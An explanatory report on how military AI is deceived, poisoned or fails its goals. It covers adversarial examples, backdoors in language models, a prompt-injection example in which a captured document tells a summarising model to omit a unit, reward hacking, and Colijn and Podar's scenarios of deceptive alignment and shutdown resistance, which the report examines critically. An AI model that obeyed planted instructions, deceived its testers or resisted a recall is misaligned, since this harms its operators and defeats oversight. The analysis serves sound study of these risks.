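# How military AI systems are compromised or fail in their goals, and how far designers can anticipate it

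## Military AI systems and the ways they go wrong

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human sight or judgement, such as finding a tank in a video feed, steering a drone that has lost its satellite signal, or ranking the missiles closing on a ship. Some of it follows hand-written rules. A growing share consists of learned models, which are programs adjusted automatically on a large set of examples until their answers are good enough to use. Either kind can break down, and an enemy can deceive it or tamper with it. It can also meet the exact goal its designers set in a way they did not want.

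### The main kinds of system

Target recognition software picks out vehicles, people or weapons in images and other sensor data. Navigation and guidance software keeps a vehicle on course and steers it onto its target. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both as already routine in Ukraine. Much of the demand arises because a remotely piloted drone needs a continuous radio link to its operator, and if jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, the drone usually crashes or drifts away. Russia has gone furthest towards doing without the link, with its V2U drone, but CSIS is inconsistent about how far. It denies in one passage that anyone has fielded end-to-end autonomy, and writes in another that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first claim seems more reliable, since CSIS describes no case of a V2U choosing and striking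 a target without human involvement.

Air defence has used machines that fire by themselves for much longer. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, too few for a person to approve each shot. The US Navy relies on Aegis, the combat system that connects a destroyer's radars to its missile launchers, and on Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for missiles that get through. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, pointed to both when she said the department had been working with autonomous weapon systems "for decades" (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

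A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that software coordinates as one. Most drones that armies fly today do not operate in swarms. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, and using a single small strike drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS. Two American products, Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND, are designed to coordinate many vehicles at once, but each coordinates only its own maker's drones.

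Decision-support systems propose targets, assessments or plans, and a person then acts on them. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence for targeting. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. In June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to help commanders with battle management and targeting. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports both that announcement and an unpublished April revision of US targeting doctrine, which foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

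The last category is general-purpose language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and sell for almost any use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Anthropic's models are the best-known case because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

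### Which of these are autonomous weapons

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". In 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, had counted Aegis and Phalanx as autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if "AI technologies" excludes older systems like these, which run on hand-written rules. Having a sailor supervise the weapons does not reconcile the statements, because US policy counts supervised weapons as autonomous.

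Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. It excludes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not, so a munition that searches for and attacks any tank of one model is autonomous.

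The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide for members of Congress, matches these categories to the common phrases: a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. But it contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, while the directive's glossary counts them as a subset. Under the directive's definition, the Navy has sailed with autonomous weapons for decades, although senior officials have never publicly confirmed that the United States has developed a lethal autonomous weapon in the primer's sense.

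CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that assigns targets to drones, arguing that the decision to strike is increasingly made there. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5 to update the directive, but no new text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 definitions are the ones to use. Supervised systems that protect a crewed ship from sudden or massed attack do not need senior review. Outsiders cannot easily check how officials apply the definitions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about specific weapons or the review of the directive.

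The directive's stated purpose is to limit failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines these as any use of force against people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets", including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The original 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered only force that resulted in damage. On a plain reading, if a ship fires a missile at an airliner and misses, that counts as an unintended engagement only under the current definition.

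A failure, in the directive's terms, is an "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". The department gives a long list of possible causes, almost unchanged since 2012:

- human error, and faulty interaction between people and machines
- malfunctions, degraded communications and mistakes in the software code
- cyber-attacks, and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain
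- jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures
- situations on the battlefield that nobody anticipated

The list includes both breakdowns and enemy action. It does not mention badly chosen goals, but it is open-ended, and some of these cases would count as unanticipated situations.

### One engagement on a ship

Failures of military AI systems can be sorted by where they start. In a malfunction, hardware or software does not meet its specification. In a compromise, an adversary makes the system perceive, decide or do something its operators did not intend. In a goal failure, there is no adversary and every component may meet its specification, but the way the system pursues its goal causes harm.

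For example, a destroyer may have its air defences in automatic mode, with an officer at the console who can stop them. In the sensing step, radar and other sensors detect objects, and software joins the detections into tracks, each with a position, a speed and a course. The software then classifies each track as a missile, a friendly aircraft, an airliner or something else. It decides which threats come first, which weapon to use against each and when to fire. Finally, the system acts by launching and guiding an interceptor or by aiming and firing a gun. The table gives invented examples of what could go wrong at each step.

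| Step | Malfunction | Compromise | Goal failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A failing receiver drops a real missile from the picture. | The enemy jams the radar, or releases decoys that echo like missiles. | Engineers tuned the tracker to give few false alarms, and it discards a small, slow drone as a bird. |
| Classifying | A coding error attaches one aircraft's identity signal to another aircraft's track. | An enemy aircraft transmits a friendly identity signal. | A model learned from records in which nearly every fast inbound object was a missile, and it labels a returning friendly jet a missile. |
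| Deciding | A clock fault puts the predicted point of interception in the wrong place. | A crowd of cheap drones draws off the ship's interceptors before the real attack. | Software with the goal of the most interceptions spends missiles on threats that would have hit empty sea. |
| Acting | The gun keeps firing after the stop command. | A part that the enemy altered at the supplier disables the launcher. | A gun with no goal except hits follows its target down across the deck of a neighbouring ship. |

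A full hazard analysis, the structured search for such failures before a system enters use, would include far more than twelve cases. Even these twelve are hard to tell apart after they happen.

Suppose a destroyer shoots down a friendly jet. The cause could be a faulty identity track, an enemy who tampered with the identity signals, or a model that learned to treat speed and direction as the marks of a missile. In all three cases, the officer would have seen the word "hostile" beside a fast inbound track, and people on other ships would have seen a launch and a falling aircraft. Investigators might replay the recorded sensor data through a clean copy of the software. If the clean copy recognises the jet, something had gone wrong in the ship's own equipment, through wear or tampering. If it repeats the mistake, either the sensor data were false or the design is at fault. Investigators would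 need an independent record of what was in the sky to check the sensor data. They would also have to inspect the code and the training data, because a coding error, corrupted training data and a badly chosen goal can all produce the same output.

US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defense secretary that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a host country after a single friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident. He said this gives adversaries a reason to trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility. The reasoning is sound, since an attacker with that aim gains most if the incident looks like an American mistake, but Gallego cited no case of this happening.

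The categories also overlap, so some real incidents will belong in two of them when sorted by cause. If a decoy works because the classifier treats every fast inbound object as a missile, the enemy has compromised the system, but by exploiting a weakness that was already there.

Official terms cover malfunction and compromise better than goal failure. The White House memorandum's definition of AI incident response covers "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks", which it groups under degraded performance or lost data. A system with a bad goal may show no degradation, since it can score very well on the goal as written. The memorandum's nearest term is steerability, the ability to shape a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". This definition takes the objectives as given, so a weapon that pursued a badly written objective would count as perfectly steerable. The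 directive's phrase "as intended or designed" is more useful because it allows for a system that performs as designed but not as intended, like the gun that fires across a neighbour's deck.

### Who builds such a system, and who comes later

The repair depends on the cause. Replacing a faulty receiver fixes the fault. A defence against one spoofing method works until the enemy finds another. A goal failure is present in every copy of the software at once, and the people able to correct it may work for a company and have never seen the ship.

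For a system that uses a general-purpose model, the chain begins with the maker of that model, who trains it on broad data and not for a particular weapon. US policy favours this arrangement. The White House has told agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to customise or build their own where security or the mission rules that out. An integrator then connects the model to sensors, weapons and displays, and may train it further on military data. Lockheed Martin and Anduril each lead an industry team that does this work for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control program.

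The programme office is the government body that turns a military need into written requirements, pays for the work and accepts the result. It decides much of the official wording of a system's goal. These arrangements are changing quickly in the United States, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026 that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 1, 2027 for the command's first operations. Until then, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems steers investment and development testing, while procurement offices in the individual services spend most of the money.

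Testers examine the system while engineers are still building it, and again under realistic conditions before forces rely on it. A new joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment, so the body that wants the system in use will also help judge whether it is ready. The operator then takes over and has authority to use or stop the system, but usually not to rewrite it. The maintainer patches and retrains it while it is in service.

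*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) places the main division in this chain at deployment. It uses "development" for the design, building and testing before that point, and "fielding" for deployment, monitoring and sustainment. The directive uses "fielding" more narrowly, for putting a weapon into operational use. The narrower sense is more useful for asking what designers should have settled beforehand.

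Records and approvals are part of what passes down the chain. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 and require teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A later engineer should therefore at least have a list of what went in. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that forbids a military service from repeating a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. This saves months of duplicated work, but it also means that a mistake in the first review can reach every later user.

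Flaws in a base model are not always easy to correct after delivery. The White House wants contracts to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under such contracts, a company that discovers a flaw in its base model would need approval before sending out a repair that materially changes the system.

A designer who leaves a failure to later developers leaves it to the integrator, the maintainer or the team that writes the next version. All three come after the maker of a base model, but only the maintainer and the next team come after the integrator. Testers and operators also come later, but they don't count as developers here. A tester can report a bad goal and an operator can switch the system off, but both must send the system back to someone else for repair.

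## Theory: why learned systems can be deceived and why assigned goals fail

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered it quite possible that armed forces would one day let a learning machine decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. He pointed out that the machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and people have to write the rules for winning those. If the rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine could well settle on a policy that would "win a nominal victory on points" and lose everything the country valued, including its own survival.

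Wiener's example of machine learning was IBM's checkers programs, which adjusted their play using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the people who had programmed them. They still played the endgame clumsily because they weighed moves as they had on a crowded board. Wiener expected war to be harder to learn, since the weapons would change before anyone had enough experience with them. He also thought that operators might not know when to switch off a fast machine until it was too late, so designers had to be sure beforehand that its purpose was "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

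He was more hopeful about deception, writing that a program that keeps revising its play may stop falling for tricks that used to beat it. That may be true of checkers, but today's learned models are vulnerable to deception because of how they learn.

### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a learned model give a wrong output. For the simplest case, suppose a recogniser takes in an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight learned in training, adds up the products, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. An image of a truck scores −1.

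An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change is too small to see, about five of the 256 brightness levels in a standard digital image, but all of them raise the score. If the average weight is 0.01 in size, each pixel adds 0.0002 on average, and 10,000 pixels add 2. The truck's score rises from −1 to +1, so the recogniser reports a tank. If the recogniser converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula, its estimated probability that the truck is a tank rises from 27% to 73%.

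Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If there are n inputs, none changes by more than ε, and the average weight has size m, the score can change by as much as ε × m × n. Whether a person notices the change depends mainly on ε, but the effect on the score also grows with n.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift an attacker achieves. So a recogniser can pass every test with grainy or dusty images and still fail against a deliberate attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy images was also a poor defence. One of their networks for reading handwritten digits misread 89.4% of attacked images, and training with noise left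 the error rate at 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise. Training a larger version on attacked images with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training, reduced the rate to 17.9%, although the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks, though more complicated than a single weighted sum, still behave much like one when their input changes only slightly. They attributed this to engineers building networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

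Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked in the training data for the reason networks can be deceived. They altered photographs very slightly so that a standard network would misread them, for example a dog as a cat, and then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the photographs just looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these photographs did well on normal ones with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people can't see them. A network learns any pattern that predicts the label, and an attacker can change the easily disturbed ones so that they indicate the wrong label.

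Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the way a network stores concepts can make it vulnerable to attack. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions. One common image model, for example, sorts pictures into 1,000 classes using only 512 numbers. The concepts have to share space, so a change aimed at one disturbs others, and an attacker can combine these disturbances. In small networks where the researchers could calculate the best attack beforehand, a standard search found attacks in almost exactly the predicted direction. They describe this sharing as sufficient but not necessary to cause the vulnerability, so a designer who eliminated it might still have a vulnerable network.

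These explanations are compatible, and in all of them the weakness results from successful training, so there is no faulty line of code to patch. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that widely used learning algorithms have no equivalent of the formal security proofs behind much of modern cryptography, and that researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke. Adversarial training, which NIST counts among the most promising defences, lowers accuracy.

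### Why an attack on one model works on another

The attacker in the example knew the weights, but an enemy usually won't. According to NIST, attackers typically get around this by training a substitute model, building the attack against it, and then using that attack on the real target.

Attacks built against one model often work on another because models that learn the same task from similar data rely on similar patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues built attacks against a deep network and tested them on a much simpler, linear model. When both models made a mistake, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Random wrong answers would have agreed about 11% of the time, since there are nine wrong digits. Ilyas and colleagues explain this by arguing that the fragile patterns are in the data, so any model is likely to learn them. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar their small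 networks were internally, and the share of attacks that carried over rose from 5% to 98% as the networks became more similar.

Attacks that fool one model don't always transfer to another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a 25-dimensional space of attacks that carried over between two digit-reading networks, which gives an attacker many directions to choose from. But the same paper presents a modified set of digits on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear model and a slightly more complex one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) separates attacks on a model's raw input, which can carry over, from attacks on its internal representations, which typically don't, because two networks can arrange their internal numbers differently even when they give identical answers.

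Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a military designer only partial protection. An enemy with similar training images could build a useful substitute model, and an enemy with the same open-source base model might build a better one. Having several models vote does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, and an attack aimed at just one of them still produced an error rate of 87.9%.

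An enemy in the field can rarely adjust every pixel, so the alteration has to go on the object itself, as paint or stickers, and still work when the distance, angle and light change. Real attackers may also use much cruder methods. NIST cites a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had used techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

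The philosopher David Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that we should not expect these attacks to be rare in war, despite the effort they take. The other side has the time and ability to prepare them, and armies most want to send machines into places where the enemy controls the surroundings. Danks expects a person who sees the image to catch most of these errors, since people don't mistake turtles for rifles. But people can't make that check if AI sifts the surveillance data and passes on only its conclusions, or if a sensor discards the original image to save memory.

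### Poisoned data, backdoors and hidden instructions

An attacker can also act earlier, during training, by inserting or changing some of the examples the model learns from. This is called data poisoning. The attacker may want to make the finished model generally useless, or to make it fail on a few chosen inputs.

A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The attacker adds training examples in which a trigger, such as an unusual mark or phrase, always appears with the answer the attacker wants. The model learns this association but works normally until the trigger appears in use. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker needs some control over both the training data and the later input. Ordinary tests can miss it because the testers don't know the trigger, and the model's accuracy without the trigger may be unchanged.

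Vassilev, in slides on attacks against generative AI, puts the share of training data that an attacker has to corrupt at only about 0.001%, but the number of corrupted documents may matter more than their share. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that joined ordinary text to a trigger followed by gibberish, then tested whether the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish. This backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and for which they made up just 0.00016% of the training data.

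Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment provides no direct evidence about image recognisers or much larger models. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they taught one to comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been added. A maintainer therefore can't assume that retraining a model on clean data has removed a backdoor.

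Attackers can exploit another weakness in language models without access to their training. The models receive instructions and reading material in the same form, as text. An analyst might ask a model to summarise 50 captured documents, one of which contains a sentence telling the reader to leave a certain unit out of the summary. The model has learned to follow instructions in text, and it has no reliable way to tell the analyst's instructions from the enemy's. Engineers call this attack prompt injection. It is direct if the attacker types the instruction into the model, and indirect if the instruction arrives, as the network company Cisco puts it, "via a third-party channel".

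The possible harm depends on what the model is connected to. Vassilev's slides show a typical business system where a language model draws on documents, databases and the web, and can also write emails and operate other software. A planted sentence could make such a system take an action as well as produce a false summary. Cisco suggests input filters and a second model to screen the text, but claims only that these reduce the risk.

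### Three ways a goal can fail

Designers want a recogniser to identify a tank by the features that make it a tank, but they train it to get as many labels right as possible, using any pattern that works. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, therefore treat adversarial examples as a mismatch between the goal people intended and the one the system learned. The same kind of mismatch can cause harm even when no enemy is involved.

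The most familiar case is a misspecified goal, where what the designers wrote differs from what they wanted. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximise production, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realises he should have stopped it months earlier. Researchers call it reward hacking when a learning system scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Williams and Yampolskiy stress that such a system is not knowingly breaking the rules, because it is doing exactly what its designers specified.

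Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the written goal is right. Suppose engineers train an attack drone in simulation and reward it only for reaching the enemy's command vehicle. In every simulated convoy, the command vehicle drives last, so the drone learns to go for the last vehicle and earns the full reward. In a real convoy, the last vehicle is an ambulance, and the drone navigates to it competently. An engineer checking the reward formula would find no error. Only varying the order of the vehicles would have revealed the problem.

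In the third form, the goal is sound and the system has learned it properly, but it fails because of distribution shift, a change in conditions from those in its training data. The same drone looks for the right vehicle but recognises it less reliably in snow because it trained on summer images. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of armies that change their uniforms during a long war. In practice, distribution shift differs from misgeneralisation because the system loses some of its skill, whereas the drone that chased the ambulance kept all of it. The distinction is less clear for a recogniser that only produces labels.

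A system that keeps adjusting itself in service can develop this sort of problem even if the weather and the enemy stay the same. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s. These controllers continually updated their estimates of how the machinery behaved. During long calm periods they received too little information, and the estimates slowly became inaccurate. The machinery would then suddenly start to oscillate, which gave the controller enough information to correct its estimates, and the oscillation stopped. Designers could not predict this because it happened only with the real machinery. A weapon that adapts over months of uneventful patrol might fail in a similar way.

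### When to engage

A goal can be misspecified because one number is missing. Suppose an air-defence system estimates that a track is hostile with probability p. Let W be the cost of wrongly engaging an innocent aircraft, and M the cost of missing a real threat. If the system fires, it does harm only when the track is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × M. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M. Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M), so the system should engage only if

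p > W / (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold rises to 90%. If a missed missile is four times as bad as a wrongful engagement, it falls to 20%. If the written goal is only to stop every threat, wrongful engagements carry no weight, so W and the threshold are both zero. The best policy under that goal is to fire at anything with the slightest chance of being hostile.

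Horvitz and colleagues ask agencies to align a system's behaviour with its technical encoding of "objectives, utilities, and tradeoffs", where a utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. Designers can't really avoid putting such numbers on lives, though they may find it distasteful. Under this model, for example, a fixed threshold of 90% implies a ratio of nine to one, even if nobody has discussed it.

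The formula omits, among other things, the price of the interceptor and the option of waiting a few seconds for better data. It also treats breaking the law as one more harm to weigh against the others. A 20% threshold would allow a ship to fire at a track four times as likely to be innocent as hostile, and a commander bound to distinguish civilians from combatants could hardly justify that by citing the formula. The formula is more useful for checking the assumptions behind a proposed threshold than for authorizing fire.

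### The same classifier in two places

The formula also needs an accurate p, which a classifier's test score does not provide. For example, a classifier might detect 95% of hostile tracks and raise a false alarm on 5% of the others. In a trial with 1,000 tracks, half of them hostile, it would give 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct.

The same classifier is then used on patrol near a busy air route, where only 1% of tracks are hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and it detects 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 tracks, so only 95 of its 590 alarms (about 16%) are correct. Its two error rates are the same as in testing, but the mix of traffic has changed, which is a distribution shift. An operator who learned to trust the alarm in the trial would now be wrong about five times out of six.

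With a 16% chance of being correct, an alarm alone would justify firing only if missing a threat did more than five times as much harm as a wrongful engagement. To make 95% of alarms correct on this patrol without detecting fewer threats, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.05%. If they added a second sensor with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, a track that set off both alarms would be hostile about 78% of the time. But two recognisers that learned from similar images probably share many mistakes, and an attack that deceives one may well deceive the other.

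### Normal accidents and opposing machines

Some accidents start in the connections between parts, even though every part may be working more or less as it should. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with two properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Its parts interact in complex ways that operators can't fully follow, and it is tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene.

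Extra equipment does not always help. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. According to the theory they describe, reorganising does not solve the problem either, because central control makes an organisation simpler but couples its parts more tightly, and decentralisation does the reverse.

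Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) applies the theory to such weapons, drawing partly on the Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. A person who approves each target can stop after the first mistake, but an autonomous weapon may repeat the mistake until someone regains control or it runs out of ammunition. Every weapon with the same software may also make the same mistake at once. Scharre therefore considers both how often a weapon is likely to fail and how much damage it could do before a human could stop it.

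Scharre also worries about unplanned interactions between opposing systems. Danks compares them to stock-market "flash crashes", in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and drove prices into sudden collapse. For example, suppose one army's system responds to any hostile activity with 1.2 times as much activity of its own, and the opposing army's system responds with 0.8 times as much. Each full exchange multiplies the activity by 0.96, so the confrontation dies down. If the second army then updates its software to respond with 0.9 times as much, each exchange multiplies the activity by 1.08, and it doubles about every nine exchanges, which could take seconds.

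The first side has changed nothing, and its system would still pass every test it passed before. Whether the confrontation is stable depends on the product of the two numbers, and each side keeps its own number secret. Stock markets adopted rules to contain flash crashes, such as suspending trading, but two armies have no higher authority that could halt their systems. Williams and Yampolskiy hold that autonomous weapons bring no new kind of failure, only much greater potential harm. That seems too narrow, because the designers of a power plant can study the whole plant, while nobody can study both sides' systems before they interact.

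The main reply to Perrow comes from researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which run complex and hazardous operations for long periods without major accidents. Karl Weick, one of them, found that such organisations put safety first, build in redundancy, train constantly and let people on the spot make decisions. A strong common culture keeps those decisions consistent, so the organisations don't have to choose between central and local control.

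Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, try to reconcile the two theories by taking time into account. An accident that is bound to happen eventually matters little if the expected wait is longer than the system's service life. But even in good organisations, people gradually find quicker ways of doing things and move away from the written procedures when nothing goes wrong for years. This becomes dangerous when an emergency suddenly requires everyone to work closely together again, because they are no longer prepared for it.

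High-reliability practice is most useful to teams such as a destroyer's crew, who can drill with the same air-defence system for years. It is less useful to a unit that receives new drone software every few weeks and faces an enemy who keeps changing tactics. Its methods also rely on people who notice when something looks slightly wrong, and an autonomous weapon removes those people from the individual engagement. They can still decide when to switch the weapon on, where to send it and whether to accept an update.

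### Which warnings fit today's target recognisers

Colijn and Podar apply several ideas from AI safety research to autonomous weapons. They illustrate most of these with short invented scenarios, which can show that a failure is conceivable but not that it is likely. One way to assess a scenario is to ask what a system would need to behave as described. This section compares those requirements with a narrow target recogniser, which labels each image it receives, does not learn in service, and keeps no plan from one image to the next.

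| Risk | Scenario or example in Colijn and Podar | What the system would need | Does it apply to a narrow recogniser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Uniforms or legal definitions change during a war. | Only a model trained on older data | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | A surveillance drone tracks aid convoys as suspicious. | A learned rule that matched the goal only in training | Yes, in a weak form |
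| Reward hacking | A system with the task of reducing gunfire noise attacks building sites and fireworks. | Freedom to choose actions that improve its score | Only during training, when it may learn irrelevant clues |
| Deceptive alignment | A system behaves well in tests, then raises false alarms in the field to avoid being shut down. | Some grasp of its own situation, and a goal that lasts beyond the test | No |
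| Resistance to shutdown | A unit ignores a recall that conflicts with "defend at all costs". | A lasting goal, and the ability to act against the order | No |

The aid convoy is a weak example of goal misgeneralisation. The drone may have mistaken trucks for military vehicles, and nothing in the scenario suggests that it had learned a different goal. The gunfire scenario is better, because a careless designer might plausibly use noise as a proxy for enemy activity. But a recogniser can't attack a building site to reduce noise. A separate planner would have to do that, and it would be the system with the bad goal.

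A narrow recogniser can behave well in tests and badly in the field without any scheming, for example because of a backdoor or a change in the mix of traffic. Testers might see the same pattern of results as they would with deceptive alignment. A simple error in hand-written rules can also produce something like the shutdown scenario. If a programmer ranks "hold this position" above "obey a recall", the system will ignore the recall until the ranking is corrected.

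Deceptive alignment and resistance to shutdown, as the paper describes them, require an agent that can plan over time and take its operators' likely actions into account. The AI agents that the Pentagon announced in June 2026 for battle management are closer to that description than any recogniser is. Colijn and Podar don't distinguish planning agents from recognisers, and conclude that "we can't reliably control Autonomous Weapons Systems" as a class. Their scenarios don't support such a broad claim, which would cover both the Phalanx gun and a planning agent that nobody has built yet. They have a stronger case when they criticise the draft text of the UN talks on autonomous weapons for relying on tests before deployment. Testers can't measure a problem they haven't thought of, and even a correct measurement can mislead once conditions change, as it did for the classifier on patrol.

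## Experiments on deceiving and corrupting military AI

A patch that deceives a model on a researcher's computer may not work on a battlefield. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, tried to measure for the Pentagon how much harder such attacks are in practice. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which American forces use cameras, radar and radio intercepts to look for a valuable enemy asset. People have time to examine only a small part of the data, so AI searches it and people check what the AI finds. The enemy wants to deceive the AI so that it misses the asset.

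They concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. Their results support this fairly well for cameras on aircraft and less well for radar. For intercepted speech, the results suggest that an enemy may not need a sophisticated attack.

### What the attacker has to know

RAND's first experiment used a standard set of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cars, ships and dogs. A small network trained on them classified 73% of new images correctly. The researchers then shifted every pixel slightly in the most damaging direction, as in the truck example above, and varied how much the attacker knew.

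| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker made the model almost useless. Blurring the attacker's own training images to imitate a different camera raised the model's accuracy only from 18% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to guard its models and training data, because an enemy without them has to spend more on building a substitute. They also warn that the photographs may be so uniform that a substitute is unusually easy to build. Military designers shouldn't rely on the exact figures for that reason, but the results still give them little reason to count on secrecy.

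The researchers tried two defences, and both had serious drawbacks. In one, the defender splits the training data among three models and keeps two in reserve in case an enemy steals the one in use. Each model learns from only a third of the data, and accuracy against an attacker with no inside knowledge was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model. The other defence scrambles the pixels in a way the enemy can't easily copy. It made the attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by 20%.

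### Patches seen from the air

The researchers next tried printed patches. They drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. Some patches were on the Jeep and others lay on the ground along its route. The attacker had full knowledge of the three detection models. Two were trained on satellite images of built-up areas and one on drone footage of a Humvee.

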